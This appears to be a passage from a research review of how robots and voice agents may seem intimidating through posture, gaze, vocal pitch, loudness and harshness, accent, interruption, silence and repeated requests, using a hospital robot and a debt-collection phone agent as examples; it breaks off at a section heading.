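In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid that lowers itself much further than Spot. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. In *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close*, Tangermann (2026) called this cowering and found it "oddly reassuring". In *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, Pearl (2026) thought it looked like respect for humanity but allowed that it might not be.

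The company says the reason is physical safety. Its press release, which Pearl quotes, describes a robot that watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) says the purpose is to avoid a collision, and notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar wheeled machines.

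Sitting down makes more sense for a robot with legs than it would for the wheeled hospital robot. A wheeled robot can usually cut power to its motors and stay where it is, but a two-legged one has to keep balancing. Agility Robotics explains in *Built for the Real World*, an essay from before the launch, that an earlier Digit would fall over if it lost contact with its external safety controller. Engineers later enabled the robot to come to a controlled stop before its power cut out. Even so, Agility kept the robots it deployed behind barriers because of "motion and stability risks". Digit 5 probably sits because a seated robot has much less far to fall, although Agility doesn't say this explicitly.

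The essay contains nothing about making robots look less threatening, so the apparent deference of Digit 5's kneeling is probably a side effect. The kneeling doesn't count as an attempt to reassure people under Cardiff University's test, which depends on whether a behaviour is there because of its effect on people.

It could still reassure people, but two journalists' reactions to a video are poor evidence of how warehouse workers would react. The Spot experiment gives some reason for doubt, since the participant who thought of stalking also felt more threatened when the robot raised or lowered its head at the last moment. A large machine that suddenly drops to the floor as someone rounds a corner might be more startling than one that stops. Digit 5 gives visible and audible signals when it is about to move, which may help.

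Agility mentions staff-only hospital areas as a possible market to enter before public places. In either setting, kneeling would not help a patient if the robot was blocking their way out.

### Gestures, and the view from a chair

People's reactions to a robot's gesture can be hard to predict. In *Collaborating eye to eye*, Arntz, Straßmann and colleagues programmed YuMi, a two-armed industrial robot made by ABB, to make three gestures that they expected to look dominant: hands on hips, crossed arms, and arms spread wide towards the viewer. YuMi has no hips and can't fully cross its arms, so the first two were approximations. The researchers designed the wide spread to be threatening, as though the robot were claiming all the space in front of it.

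In an online experiment, 115 people watched short videos of the gestures and rated the robot on five-point scales, where higher numbers mean a milder impression.

| Gesture | Submissive | Friendly | Harmless | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms spread wide | 3.15 | 3.60 | 3.79 | 3.63 |
| Hands on hips | 3.18 | 3.26 | 3.66 | 3.33 |
| Arms crossed | 2.93 | 3.21 | 3.41 | 3.07 |

People rated the open-arms gesture, which Arntz and colleagues had designed as a threat, as the most harmless and the friendliest. The researchers' summary describes it as the more threatening gesture, but their averages show the opposite. Perhaps people saw the open arms as a greeting. Crossed arms seemed significantly more dominant than hands on hips, even though crossing them makes the body more compact. This doesn't fit a simple rule that taking up more space looks more dominant. People may have responded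 to crossed arms as they would in a human, where the pose often means disagreement or refusal.

All three gestures scored above the middle of the scale for harmlessness, so none of them was very alarming. But people watched the gestures on video and didn't have to work within reach of the arms.

The researchers also filmed each gesture from the eye levels of an average standing man, an average standing woman and a seated person. The robot seemed slightly more dominant from the seated height than from the standing man's (2.98 against 3.18, where lower means more dominant) and slightly less friendly (3.29 against 3.44). Height did not significantly affect how threatening the robot seemed. The results suggest that a seated patient may see the hospital robot as slightly more dominant than a standing nurse does.

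Leaning forward is harder to classify because it changes the robot's posture and also brings its head closer to the person. Any discomfort could therefore be due to distance alone.

### Fast, slow and jerky movement

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and stress of speech, and it lets a person say the same words in many ways. *From Vocal Prosody to Movement Prosody, from HRI to Understanding Humans* (Scales, Aubergé and Aycard, 2023) extends the idea to how a robot drives. The robot can make the same trip smoothly, hesitantly or in jerks, and people will draw conclusions from the difference.

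Scales and colleagues filmed a wheeled robot in 450 combinations of movement and appearance. Its top speed was 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 m/s. In some runs it sped up and slowed down smoothly. In others it paused its acceleration for 0.3 seconds at a time, which was meant to look hesitant, or jittered about five times a second. The robot's eyes were round, squinting or switched off. The team also loosened the wheels and head of one robot so that it wobbled.

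They then showed the videos to 65 people, who had to choose one adjective from each pair of opposites. For each setting, the table lists the adjectives people chose significantly more often than expected.

| Setting | Aggressive or gentle | Strong or weak | Nice or disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Gentle | Weak | Nice |
| Fast | Aggressive | Strong | Disagreeable |
| Jerky | Aggressive | Weak | Disagreeable |
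| Hesitant | Neither | Weak | Neither |
| Round eyes | Gentle | Strong | Nice |
| Squinting eyes | Neither | Strong | Neither |
| Eyes off | Neither | Weak | Disagreeable |

Fast movement was the only setting that made the robot seem both aggressive and strong, and intimidation usually combines these two impressions. Jerky movement made a robot seem hostile but weak. NAO seemed capable with its hands on its hips, but the pose did not make it seem more threatening. A robot that drives quickly at a patient's chair may therefore suggest both power and hostility. The fast speed was only 0.75 m/s, about half of walking pace.

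Forcing people to choose probably made these impressions look firmer than they were. In an earlier version of the experiment, 42 people could answer that neither adjective fitted, and they chose that answer 30 to 45% of the time for each pair. Several participants said that the videos looked alike or that they had answered at random. Scales and colleagues also analysed each setting separately, so they can't say how people would judge a robot that was both fast and jerky.

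Speed still had a strong influence on whether people called the robot aggressive when they met it in person. In this test, 22 students stood still while the robot drove towards them and stopped 50 cm away. Jerkiness had only a slight influence on whether they called it aggressive, but it mattered much more to whether the robot seemed confident and sturdy.

These answers seem to conflict with the poster experiment by Joosse and colleagues, in which speed made no difference. But the students were describing the robot's character, and people may readily do that without feeling or acting differently.

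Making a robot look weak can also influence people. Scales and colleagues describe earlier research in which isolated elderly people gave voice commands to a small butler robot. When the robot made mistakes such as bumping into a wall, the participants became more attached to it and started taking care of it. The researchers see possible health benefits, because looking after something keeps people active. But a company could use apparent frailty to make people feel guilty about refusing a robot, which would be closer to manipulation than to intimidation.

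### Eyes and gaze

Eye shape seems to affect a robot's apparent character more than head direction does. Scales and colleagues designed squinting eyes to look cold and unsettling, but people found them authoritative and strong, and no more aggressive than expected. Switching the eyes off made the robot seem more disagreeable, so removing the eyes is not an easy way to make a robot less unsettling.

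Turning the head towards or away from the viewer made almost no difference in the forced-choice experiment. It also had no significant effect on any of the ten adjective pairs in person, where Scales and colleagues had expected it to matter more.

Spot has no face, but people who met it took the gripper at the end of its arm for a head and were more sensitive to being looked at. When the arm was up, one participant felt "a bit intimidated" because the robot matched their eye level, and two others also disliked the tall version partly because of its gaze. Hashimoto and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xu and colleagues where people could feel more secure when a four-legged robot faced them without gazing at them. People in that study also preferred to keep further from a robot standing still, because they couldn't tell what it would do next. A robot that stops and gazes at someone may therefore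 be more worrying than one that is clearly heading elsewhere.

These experiments don't clearly separate the effect of gaze from that of the rest of the body. NAO looked at the viewer only in its expansive postures, so some of its apparent dominance may have come from its gaze. Spot's gripper reached eye level only when its legs were also straight. For the hospital robot, it would be sensible to keep anything that resembles a face below the patient's eye level or turned slightly aside. Sensors elsewhere on its body could still track the patient.

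### Expressive robots that behave badly

Designers often give robots gestures, nods and eye contact to put people at ease. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a robot behaves badly. Fifty people held conversations and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of them and stayed motionless with others. It sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted people or pushed illogical suggestions.

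When the robot Pepper was rude or gave bad advice, people trusted it less and it had less influence on their decisions, whether or not it used friendly body language.

The expressive robot did produce a different bodily response. When it broke the norms of conversation, people's oxytocin levels rose. The people with the highest levels during these errors trusted the robot least and took its advice least often, even though oxytocin is popularly associated with love and bonding. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the rise in oxytocin reflected suspicion. This correlation doesn't show that oxytocin made anyone suspicious.

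Ayaz and colleagues measured trust, and people can distrust a robot without fearing it. Their participants could also easily ignore Pepper's advice, while a patient may be less sure about ignoring a robot parked between their chair and the door.

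## Loudness, pitch and harshness of voice

Distance and posture matter only when a machine has a body, but a voice can also intimidate someone over the phone. The hospital robot and the phone agent can each say their one sentence at any volume and pitch, smoothly or harshly. Phoneticians call these cues paralinguistic, meaning that a transcript leaves them out.

### How a voice conveys size and aggression

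Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate. The rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, which people hear mainly as pitch. It averages about 115 vibrations per second (Hz) in men's normal speech. Long, loose folds vibrate more slowly than short, tense ones.

The throat and mouth then filter the sound, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others. The strengthened bands, called resonances or formants, are lower in a longer vocal tract. Making the tract 10% longer, for example by lowering the larynx, lowers the resonances by about 10%. A speaker can do this without changing the pitch.

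Large animals tend to have longer vocal folds and vocal tracts than small ones, so low sounds suggest a large body. In 1977 the zoologist Eugene Morton observed that birds and mammals make low, harsh sounds when hostile and higher, purer ones when frightened or friendly. The phonetician John Ohala extended the idea to human speech in 1984. Researchers now call it the frequency code, in which low sounds convey large size and dominance, and high sounds convey small size and submission. Harshness comes from irregular vibration of the vocal folds, which also makes a voice seem lower than it is.

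Angry people often shout, and shouts are high-pitched, which is a problem for the frequency code. In *Human roars communicate upper-body strength more effectively than do screams* (Raine, Pisanski and colleagues, 2019), 61 drama and acting students imagined themselves in a battle. When the men said "That's enough, I'm coming for you!", their pitch averaged 312 Hz, well over an octave above an ordinary male voice and slightly higher than the 289 Hz they averaged when begging an attacker for mercy. The threats were also louder and harsher than the pleas, and those differences fit aggression much better than the difference in pitch does.

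### Why loud and low are hard to combine

In *The Role of Loudness in Vocal Intimidation*, Anikin, Valente and colleagues (2023) argue that there is also a loudness code, and that it conflicts with the frequency code. They recorded 3,279 vocalisations, most of them wordless, by 72 people in France and Sweden. Separate groups tried to sound small and then large, weak and then strong, or submissive and then aggressive. Everyone also yelled at an imaginary opponent in a fight.

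The table compares each attempt with the same people's relaxed speech. An increase of 6 decibels (dB) doubles the sound pressure, and a rise of 12 semitones, or one octave, doubles the frequency.

| Trying to sound | Change in level | Change in pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.5 dB | +16 semitones |
| Large | +11.7 dB | +2.6 semitones |
| Weak | −5.8 dB | +3.4 semitones |
| Strong | +13.7 dB | +7.2 semitones |
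| Submissive | −1.1 dB | +5.2 semitones |
| Aggressive | +15.5 dB | +7.0 semitones |
| Intimidating in a fight | about +25 to 30 dB | +15 semitones |

The frequency code predicted people's voices well only when they tried to convey size. Their voices were more than an octave lower when they tried to sound large than when they tried to sound small, with resonances that suggested a vocal tract nearly 3 cm longer. To sound strong or aggressive, they mostly got louder, and their pitch also rose.

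To speak louder, a person pushes air harder through the vocal folds, which makes them vibrate faster, raising the pitch. High frequencies also leave the mouth more efficiently than low ones. Opening the mouth wide lets out more sound, but it also raises the lowest resonance and makes the vowel sound more like "ah". When people yelled particular vowels as loudly as they could, "ah" was about 6 dB louder than "ee".

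Anikin and colleagues tested the link between loudness and pitch by asking people to make five sounds, from their quietest to their loudest, without trying to convey anything. Pitch rose by 1.9 semitones in women and 1.7 in men for every 6 dB, or by most of an octave over the 30 dB between a quiet voice and a yell. People may partly compensate for the higher pitch by making their voices harsher, since the yells in the imaginary fights contained much more chaotic vibration than most of the other sounds.

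Four listening experiments with a total of 498 people tested how listeners perceive such sounds. In one, 51 people sorted sounds and pictures by pressing one of two keys. They were faster and more accurate when the louder sound shared a key with the larger picture. The two sounds differed only in playback level, by 12 dB, so people seem to connect loudness with size without being asked to.

Another 125 people rated recordings of all kinds for size, strength and aggression. The speakers' attempts generally worked, but the three impressions overlapped. For example, speakers trying to sound large also sounded stronger and more aggressive.

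The remaining two experiments used the same 599 yells. When 162 people heard them at their natural relative loudness, an extra 6 dB raised the speaker's intimidation rating by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher-pitched yells also seemed more intimidating, contrary to the frequency code. Anikin and colleagues then set all the yells to the same peak level and played them to another 160 people. With the levels matched, a higher pitch no longer made women sound larger, and it made men sound slightly smaller. Low pitch therefore suggests size only when it doesn't reduce loudness.

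A low, loud voice may reveal real strength. Among people yelling in the imaginary fights, those with a stronger grip were louder at a given pitch, or lower at a given loudness. Raine and colleagues looked for acoustic cues to strength in roars, screams and speech and found no consistent ones, although listeners could judge strength from the voice to some extent. The link therefore needs confirming.

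The speakers and listeners studied by Anikin and colleagues were all literate adults living in Europe, and none was in a real confrontation. A phone agent is also more likely to ask "Would you like to settle this today?" in an ordinary voice than to roar, and the size of these effects may be quite different in ordinary speech.

### A voice without vocal folds

Anikin and colleagues recorded only people, so the following points about synthetic voices are inferences. A machine has no lungs or vocal folds, so its software can set pitch, resonances, harshness and volume separately. It could combine a pitch of 90 Hz with the resonances of a very long vocal tract and the volume of a shout. Few people could produce that voice, and those who could would probably be large and strong. If listeners take the voice as a sign of strength, a machine could seem strong even if it couldn't lift anything.

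When researchers lower the pitch of a recording by computer, its loudness stays the same, and listeners tend to hear the speaker as more dominant. Anikin and colleagues point out that a real speaker who lowered their pitch would lose loudness, so these experiments may exaggerate how much more dominant people sound when they lower their pitch. But the experiments may be a fairly good guide to synthetic voices, which can be lowered in pitch without losing loudness.

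A speech model trained on recordings of people will probably raise its pitch along with its volume by default, since loud speech in its training data is usually high as well. The unnatural combination of a loud voice and a low pitch is more likely to come from a separate pitch setting, or from an amplifier that raises the volume afterwards. Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies badly, though listeners can still hear a low pitch from the harmonics, the higher tones at multiples of the fundamental frequency.

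### Playback level and vocal effort

A volume control scales the whole signal equally, while vocal effort changes qualities such as pitch, harshness and the strength of the harmonics. A shout therefore still sounds like a shout when played quietly, and turning up a murmur makes it sound closer.

When Anikin and colleagues set recorded yells to the same volume, yells in which people could make any sound they liked were still by far the most intimidating, probably because they were much harsher than yells of a prescribed vowel. The researchers also suspect that listeners can estimate how loud a voice originally was, even after the recording's volume has been changed.

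In *Voice quality in affect cueing* (2013), Yanushevskaya, Gobl and Ní Chasaide separated loudness from voice quality in synthesised speech. They started with a man saying the Swedish phrase "ja adjö" in an ordinary voice and made whispery, breathy, creaky, harsh and tense versions. Sixteen listeners then matched each version with a louder or quieter copy of the ordinary voice. The ordinary voice had to be raised by 3.1 dB to sound as loud as the tense version and by 2.6 dB to sound as loud as the harsh one.

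Sixteen women then rated all the versions on scales such as relaxed to stressed and apologetic to indignant. The altered voices consistently conveyed more feeling than the copies that matched them only in loudness. They still conveyed feeling in a second experiment, when Yanushevskaya and colleagues made them all equally loud. Extra loudness strengthened impressions such as stress or indignation when the voice was already tense or ordinary, but it had little effect by itself.

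This seems to conflict with the yelling experiments, where loudness was important. But the matched copies covered a range of only about 10 dB, while people yelling in an imaginary fight were 25 to 30 dB louder than in their normal speech. The louder yells also took more effort to produce, so part of the apparent effect of loudness may be due to effort.

Very loud sound can frighten people regardless of voice quality. A sudden loud noise can set off the startle reflex, and sound above some level is painful. A hospital would therefore need to set limits on both the volume and the style of its robot's voice. Turning the robot down at night would make "Please come with me now" less startling, but it would not remove any harshness from the voice.

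Customers can adjust the volume of a phone agent's voice but not its pitch, tension or harshness, so the company has more influence over those qualities than over loudness.

### A robot gets louder as it approaches

When a robot moves closer, its voice gets louder at the patient's ear even if its volume setting stays the same. In open space, sound from a small source spreads over a sphere, and the area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. Halving the distance makes the sound four times as intense, an increase of about 6 dB:

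change in level = 20 × log₁₀(old distance ÷ new distance)

If the hospital robot moves from 2 m to 0.5 m from the patient, its voice becomes about 12 dB louder at the patient's ear (20 × log₁₀(4)), ignoring reflections. The volunteers in France and Sweden raised their normal speech by roughly the same amount to sound large. In a hospital room the increase would be smaller, because the walls and ceiling reflect sound back to the patient wherever the robot is.

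A robot's voice gets louder to a patient as the robot approaches, and this could be more noticeable if it talks while it drives. At 1 m/s, it would move from 2 m to 0.5 m away in a second and a half, about as long as it takes to say "Please come with me now" slowly. The last word could then reach the patient up to 12 dB louder than the first. People quickly notice sounds that grow rapidly louder, which often mean something is approaching.

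The robot's voice would not take on the pitch or harshness of a shout as it approached, so the patient would probably hear it as nearer rather than angrier. The robot can still easily correct for the change in loudness by keeping the amplitude of its speech proportional to its distance from the patient, using a quarter of the amplitude at 0.5 m that it used at 2 m. It could also stop moving before it speaks.

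### Threat in neutral words

Forensic phoneticians' research on what police and courts call a "threatening tone of voice" is more relevant to polite requests than evidence from roars and yells. In one English case, a man in a police cell told a custody officer that he would "do summat about it" when he got out, and that it wouldn't involve guns. The officer took this as a repeat of an earlier threat to kill, partly because of the man's aggressive tone.

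For *Ratings of 'threat' and 'intent' by listeners exposed to neutrally-worded utterances*, Watt, Kelly and Llamas recorded eight British men reading "I know where you live". The men read it without instructions and also in whatever way they thought threatening. They also read it within a friendly script and a menacing one, and the researchers then cut out the surrounding words. Native speakers of Arabic, Swedish, Hebrew and Norwegian recorded translations.

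Thirty English-speaking listeners distinguished the threatening versions from the neutral ones more consistently in English than in the other languages, none of which they knew. Watt and colleagues concluded that tone has a fairly small effect by itself, though it may be the deciding factor. That seems plausible for a sentence like this one, which is already a familiar threat, because a menacing tone helps the listener choose between its two meanings. "Please come with me now" has no second meaning of this kind, so tone may have less effect on how people understand it.

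Tompkinson's *Spoken Threats from Production to Perception* describes an experiment that suggests the opposite. One man recorded "I know where you live" and "I wouldn't do that if I were you", and a computer shifted his average pitch to 90, 115 or 140 Hz. Forty listeners found the lowest pitch the most threatening and the highest the least. Pitch made more difference to the second sentence, which listeners found less threatening overall. Delivery may therefore matter more when the words are milder, although two sentences from one speaker are limited evidence.

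Tompkinson also used a harmless remark about sports fans and televised football, which a German speaker had recorded in five kinds of voice: ordinary, creaky, whispery, harsh and falsetto. Eighty people who didn't speak German rated how threatening he sounded. They rated the harsh voice most threatening and the falsetto least.

Some of the listeners had been told that the recordings were bomb threats. This hardly affected ratings of the harsh voice, which scored high whether or not listeners had been told. It made the other four voices seem more threatening, especially the whisper. A harsh voice can therefore seem threatening without any menacing context. However, all the recordings came from one man, and people who understand that a sentence is about football might be less worried by it.

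### Low voices and bomb warnings

Tompkinson and colleagues had 85 listeners rate simulated bomb warnings, so the words themselves could intimidate. Twelve students recorded two sentences, one of them "There's a bomb at York Station. It will go off this afternoon". Each read both sentences twice, stressing "will" once and "this" once, which gave 48 recordings. The researchers filtered them to sound like landline calls.

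Listeners found voices more threatening when they perceived them as lower. Average ratings of pitch and threat had a correlation of −0.49 for the men's recordings but no reliable relationship for the women's. Measured fundamental frequency didn't predict threat, and neither did pitch range, the stressed word or the choice of sentence.

One possible explanation is that listeners called some voices low partly because the voices were harsh, since harshness lowers apparent pitch. The order of the questions could also have mattered. Everyone rated each voice's pitch and speed just before rating its threat, and calling a voice very low may make someone readier to call it threatening. The experiments in which a computer changed the pitch are better evidence that low pitch itself has an effect.

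Results for speaking speed are mixed. Speed made no significant difference to the 85 listeners, but slower voices seemed more threatening in the follow-up with photographs of faces. In the German football recordings, making the speech 10% faster or slower had no effect.

People may raise or lower their pitch when they try to sound threatening. When Tompkinson asked 27 speakers to read possible threats in a neutral and then a threatening tone, they tended to raise their pitch and vary it more in the threatening versions. Those versions were not significantly louder, so extra vocal effort may not explain the change in pitch. Listeners rated them as more threatening than the neutral versions. A University of York summary of research on real and simulated threats reports that some speakers raised their volume, pitch or tempo and others lowered them. A rule against low-pitched voices would therefore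 miss many ways of sounding threatening.

Judging intimidation by pitch would catch speakers who mean no harm. In a Danish case that Tompkinson describes, a man accused of threatening to cut a colleague's throat said that people often thought he was angry because his voice was so deep. The court convicted him anyway. People have little control over the length of their vocal folds, but a company chooses its phone agent's pitch and can change it if customers find the voice menacing.

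### Accent

The man who recorded "I know where you live" at three pitches also spoke in two accents. Listeners found him more threatening with a London Cockney accent than with Received Pronunciation, the standard accent traditionally associated with educated people in England. Since he produced both, the difference can't be due to a naturally deeper or rougher voice. The result fits earlier experiments in which mock jurors tended to judge speakers with non-standard accents more harshly.

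Tompkinson and colleagues found no significant effect of accent on threat. Their speakers used their own accents: standard southern English, Northern Irish, or English spoken by native speakers of Arabic or Persian. This was more realistic, but there were only four speakers for each accent, so differences between individual speakers could have hidden a modest bias. The listeners may also not have shared the stereotypes.

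Synthetic speech is closer to the experiment with one man and two accents, because a company can give the same artificial voice several accents. If a lender gives its phone agent a regional accent to make it seem friendly, some customers might hear it as more threatening. Their reaction would come from their own prejudice, but the lender's choice of accent would have prompted it.

### Disagreement between listeners

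No voice will suit everyone. Tompkinson and colleagues found that their 85 listeners disagreed widely, even after each person's ratings were adjusted for that person's own average and spread. The disagreement therefore did not arise only because some people used higher numbers than others.

A company that picks a phone agent's voice by its average rating could choose one that most customers find unremarkable and a few find frightening. Software that learns to detect hostile voices from examples people have labelled has a similar problem, because those people may disagree about which voices are hostile.

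## Interruption, silence and persistence

Even a voice that nobody finds hostile can pressure people through its timing. For example, a phone agent could ask "Would you like to settle this today?" in a soft, friendly tone, then talk over the answer or ask again after the customer says no.

### How people take turns

People leave very little time between one speaker and the next. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages, some spoken in small indigenous communities and some by millions of people. Speakers of all ten avoided talking at once or leaving long silences. The average gap before an answer to a yes-or-no question was 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that the average ranged from 7 milliseconds for Japanese to 469 for Danish.

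According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, finding a word and preparing to say it takes at least 600 milliseconds, so to reply quickly, listeners must start planning their answer while the other person is still talking.

Listeners also can't be relying on silence to tell them when to speak. For *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors. When the speakers didn't overlap, the median gap between them was 0.38 seconds, but the median pause within one person's turn was 0.51 seconds. A listener who waited for half a second of silence before speaking would often interrupt someone who had only paused.

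### How a voice agent decides when to speak

Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) reported in *Everything Counts* that most commercial voice interfaces and social robots still waited for silence, although researchers had developed better methods.

The software checks whether the incoming sound contains speech. When the speech stops, a timer starts, and if the silence lasts long enough, the agent treats the person's turn as over and replies. If it detects speech while it is talking, it usually stops. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes this as the default for the company's speech-to-speech models. OpenAI's reference page *Client Secrets* gives the standard wait as 500 milliseconds and warns that with a shorter one the model "may jump in on short pauses from the user".

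The invented call below uses the standard wait and assumes that the agent needs 0.3 seconds to produce a reply.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The agent finishes asking "Would you like to settle this today?" |
| 0.6 s | The customer begins: "I could maybe..." |
| 1.6 s | The customer stops to find the words |
| 2.1 s | The silence reaches 0.5 s and the agent treats the answer as complete |
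| 2.4 s | The agent says "Great, which card would you like to use?" |
| 2.6 s | The customer goes on, "...pay half on Friday", and the two voices collide |

Nobody designed this agent to interrupt. A wait of 1.2 seconds would have let the person finish answering, but it would have delayed every reply by 0.7 seconds. Like a short time to contact, a short wait gives people less time to respond.

Frightened people may be especially likely to be cut off. The review *More than a face* reports that highly socially anxious people speak more slowly and pause more often and for longer. Saying "um" during a pause should stop the timer from starting, but anxious speakers also pause silently. This evidence is indirect because fear of being judged may affect speech differently from fear of a lender.

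Being cut off can also make someone who stutters more likely to pause again. For *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter, and 25 said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. One described "a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse". When the researchers retuned a speech recogniser using recordings of people who stutter, it cut people off 79% less often. Some phones let people hold down a button while they speak, and all 27 participants who had this feature found it useful.

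Hospital patients may also need more time to finish speaking. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that people with dementia spoke more slowly, and recommends that systems wait longer before treating someone's turn as finished.

Software can also use a speaker's words to judge whether a sentence sounds complete. Jiang and colleagues tested both of OpenAI's methods. The silence-based detector mistook 52.5% of pauses within a turn for the end of it, compared with 1.8% for the word-based detector. But the word-based detector caught only 30% of real endings, compared with 96% for the silence-based one. It may have detected some of the others too late to count, because the researchers allowed three seconds and its default setting can wait up to four. The best system they tested, which predicts who will speak next, caught 85% of endings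 and misjudged 5.5% of pauses.

A detector's mistake doesn't always affect the customer. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) compared three systems in 77 test calls each. One of them, Pipecat, wrongly split the other party's lines 513 times, but it joined the pieces before answering, and the two voices overlapped only once.

Misunderstandings can still occur when speakers don't overlap. In one test the other party said, in Spanish, "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". In 26 attempts, Pipecat and a second system, LiveKit, replied with the corrected amount once and the wrong one 11 times. The remaining replies didn't show which amount the agent had understood. Speech recognition errors may account for some of these results. If a nervous customer corrects an offer halfway through, the phone agent could accept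 the first amount.

### Interrupting

*Let Me Finish First* (Cumbal, Kantharaju and colleagues, 2024) cites research on human conversation that links interruption with power and dominance, but people also interrupt to help. In the recordings by Jiang and colleagues, annotators marked 2.6 interruptions per minute in collaborative conversations and 2.5 in arguments, so an interruption alone doesn't show that someone is trying to dominate.

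Machines that interrupt make a similar impression. *How Agents' Turn-taking Strategies Influence Impressions and Response Behaviors* reports two studies, including a Wizard of Oz study in which people talked to an artificial interviewer. Agents that started speaking too early seemed less agreeable and more assertive. People also trusted the robot Pepper less when it interrupted them, though it gave some of them bad advice as well. None of these experiments shows that a machine's interruptions frighten anyone.

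### Refusing to yield

In Jiang's recordings, speakers who lost the floor to an interruption kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds before they stopped.

In *Designing the Impression of Social Agents' Real-time Interruption Handling*, Gebhard, Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) tested how long a machine can keep talking after a person interrupts it. They asked 42 people to interrupt Tom, a life-sized character on a screen, when he got their field of study wrong, raised a topic to be avoided or talked for too long. In the fastest condition, Tom fell silent 0.6 to 1.0 seconds after the person began speaking. In the other two, he talked for one or two seconds longer.

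| Tom's extra talking time | Dominance | Friendliness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 4.10 | 3.63 |
| 1 second | 3.27 | 3.98 | 3.51 |
| 2 seconds | 3.39 | 3.85 | 3.39 |

Tom seemed more dominant the longer he kept talking. The differences were small, and most of the increase came with the first extra second. That second brought his total to between 1.6 and 2.0 seconds, only slightly longer than the human median, so people may expect machines to yield faster than other people do.

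Cumbal and colleagues found that how a machine refuses to give way to an interruption may affect how much people like it more than whether it refuses. Forty people, working in pairs, had to get information from three talkative cartoon aliens. One alien ignored interruptions, one stopped and answered straight away, and one stopped but said something like "Hold on, let me finish first" and completed its speech before answering. On a five-point likability scale, the alien that ignored interruptions scored 3.83, the one that answered straight away scored 3.76, and the one that asked to finish scored 3.11. People found it harder to get a word in with the alien that ignored them than with the one that answered straight away, but they didn't like it less.

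The researchers suggest that people blamed the first alien's behaviour on technical limitations, while the third made clear that it put its own speech first. Customers might also forgive a phone agent for talking over them if they think it can't hear them. The comparison is limited, though, because the aliens were part of a game and people didn't owe them money.

Companies can easily set a voice agent to keep talking when someone interrupts. OpenAI's settings, for example, include one that makes the model finish its reply. An ordinary transcript wouldn't show that the agent had talked over the person, because it puts overlapping lines one after the other.

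### Leaving a silence

Because people normally answer quickly, even a short silence can carry meaning. Stivers and colleagues found that people took longer to say no than to say yes. A customer who asks "Could I pay half?" and hears nothing for a second may therefore expect a refusal, and may offer more before the agent replies.

Silence won't have the same effect everywhere. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half the silences in conversations among speakers of Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, lasted longer than 0.9 seconds. Researchers have described speakers in the Nordic countries as comfortable with long silences, though *The Origin of Protoconversation* notes that nobody has measured this systematically.

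The little evidence on machines suggests that pausing does not make them intimidating. In the studies of artificial interviewers, agents that left pauses between turns seemed more agreeable. But a pause that lets someone finish speaking is different from one that follows "Would you like to settle this today?" and lasts until the customer gives in. No experiments seem to have tested whether a robot or voice agent can win a concession by staying silent after a request.

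Some silences are only processing time. When Jiang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Live, its replies began a median of 1.2 seconds after the person finished speaking, including network delay. A customer can't tell this kind of delay from a deliberate pause to wait for a better offer.

A robot's silence might be harder to bear than a phone agent's because the robot is still in the room. If it says "Please come with me now" and then waits beside a patient's chair, the patient has to keep refusing by staying seated.

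### Repeating a polite request

A phone agent can repeat a request with almost no effort after a customer says no, but the customer has to refuse each time and may get tired or begin to feel rude. This concern has led lawmakers to limit how often debt collectors may call. Studies of turn-taking are of little help here because they examine how one turn follows another, not how many times someone asks.

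Some repetition is built into voice software. OpenAI lets developers set the model to speak again if the person has said nothing for a chosen period of 5 to 30 seconds. This is useful when the line has gone quiet, but it also prompts customers who are silent because they don't want to answer.

*When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with a robot. In a simulated hospital storeroom, 32 volunteers played a nurse choosing food, fluids and pills for a patient, with help from a two-armed mobile robot. Each did the task twice.

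In one version, the robot followed people closely. Whenever they turned or moved without speaking, it offered help with lines such as "I will be here if you need help". If they kept talking to it without facing it, the robot didn't answer and asked them to look at it. The other version answered whichever way they faced, and came over only when they asked or when the situation suggested they needed help.

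Volunteers rated the insistent robot 2.88 out of 5 for intrusiveness and the selective one 1.91. Most found the robot's closeness unnecessary and invasive, though Hriscu and colleagues don't say how many. Yet 14 people preferred the insistent robot, 15 preferred the selective one and three had no preference. Those who preferred the insistent robot admitted it was more intrusive but valued its company in an unfamiliar place. Those who preferred the selective robot said they felt more independent and under less pressure.

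The insistent robot spoke only slightly more, about 28 times per session compared with 26. People may have objected mainly to its closeness and to when it spoke, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because the robot's movement and speech changed together. Ratings of how pleasant, excited and in control people felt differed little between the versions, so there is no clear sign that the insistent robot scared anyone.

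It was also offering help, which the volunteers could ignore. A patient who doesn't want to go for a scan is in a different position when the robot says "Please come with me now" for the fourth time. None of the experiments described here, including the one by Hriscu and colleagues, tested whether people give in to repeated requests.

### What benchmarks of voice models count

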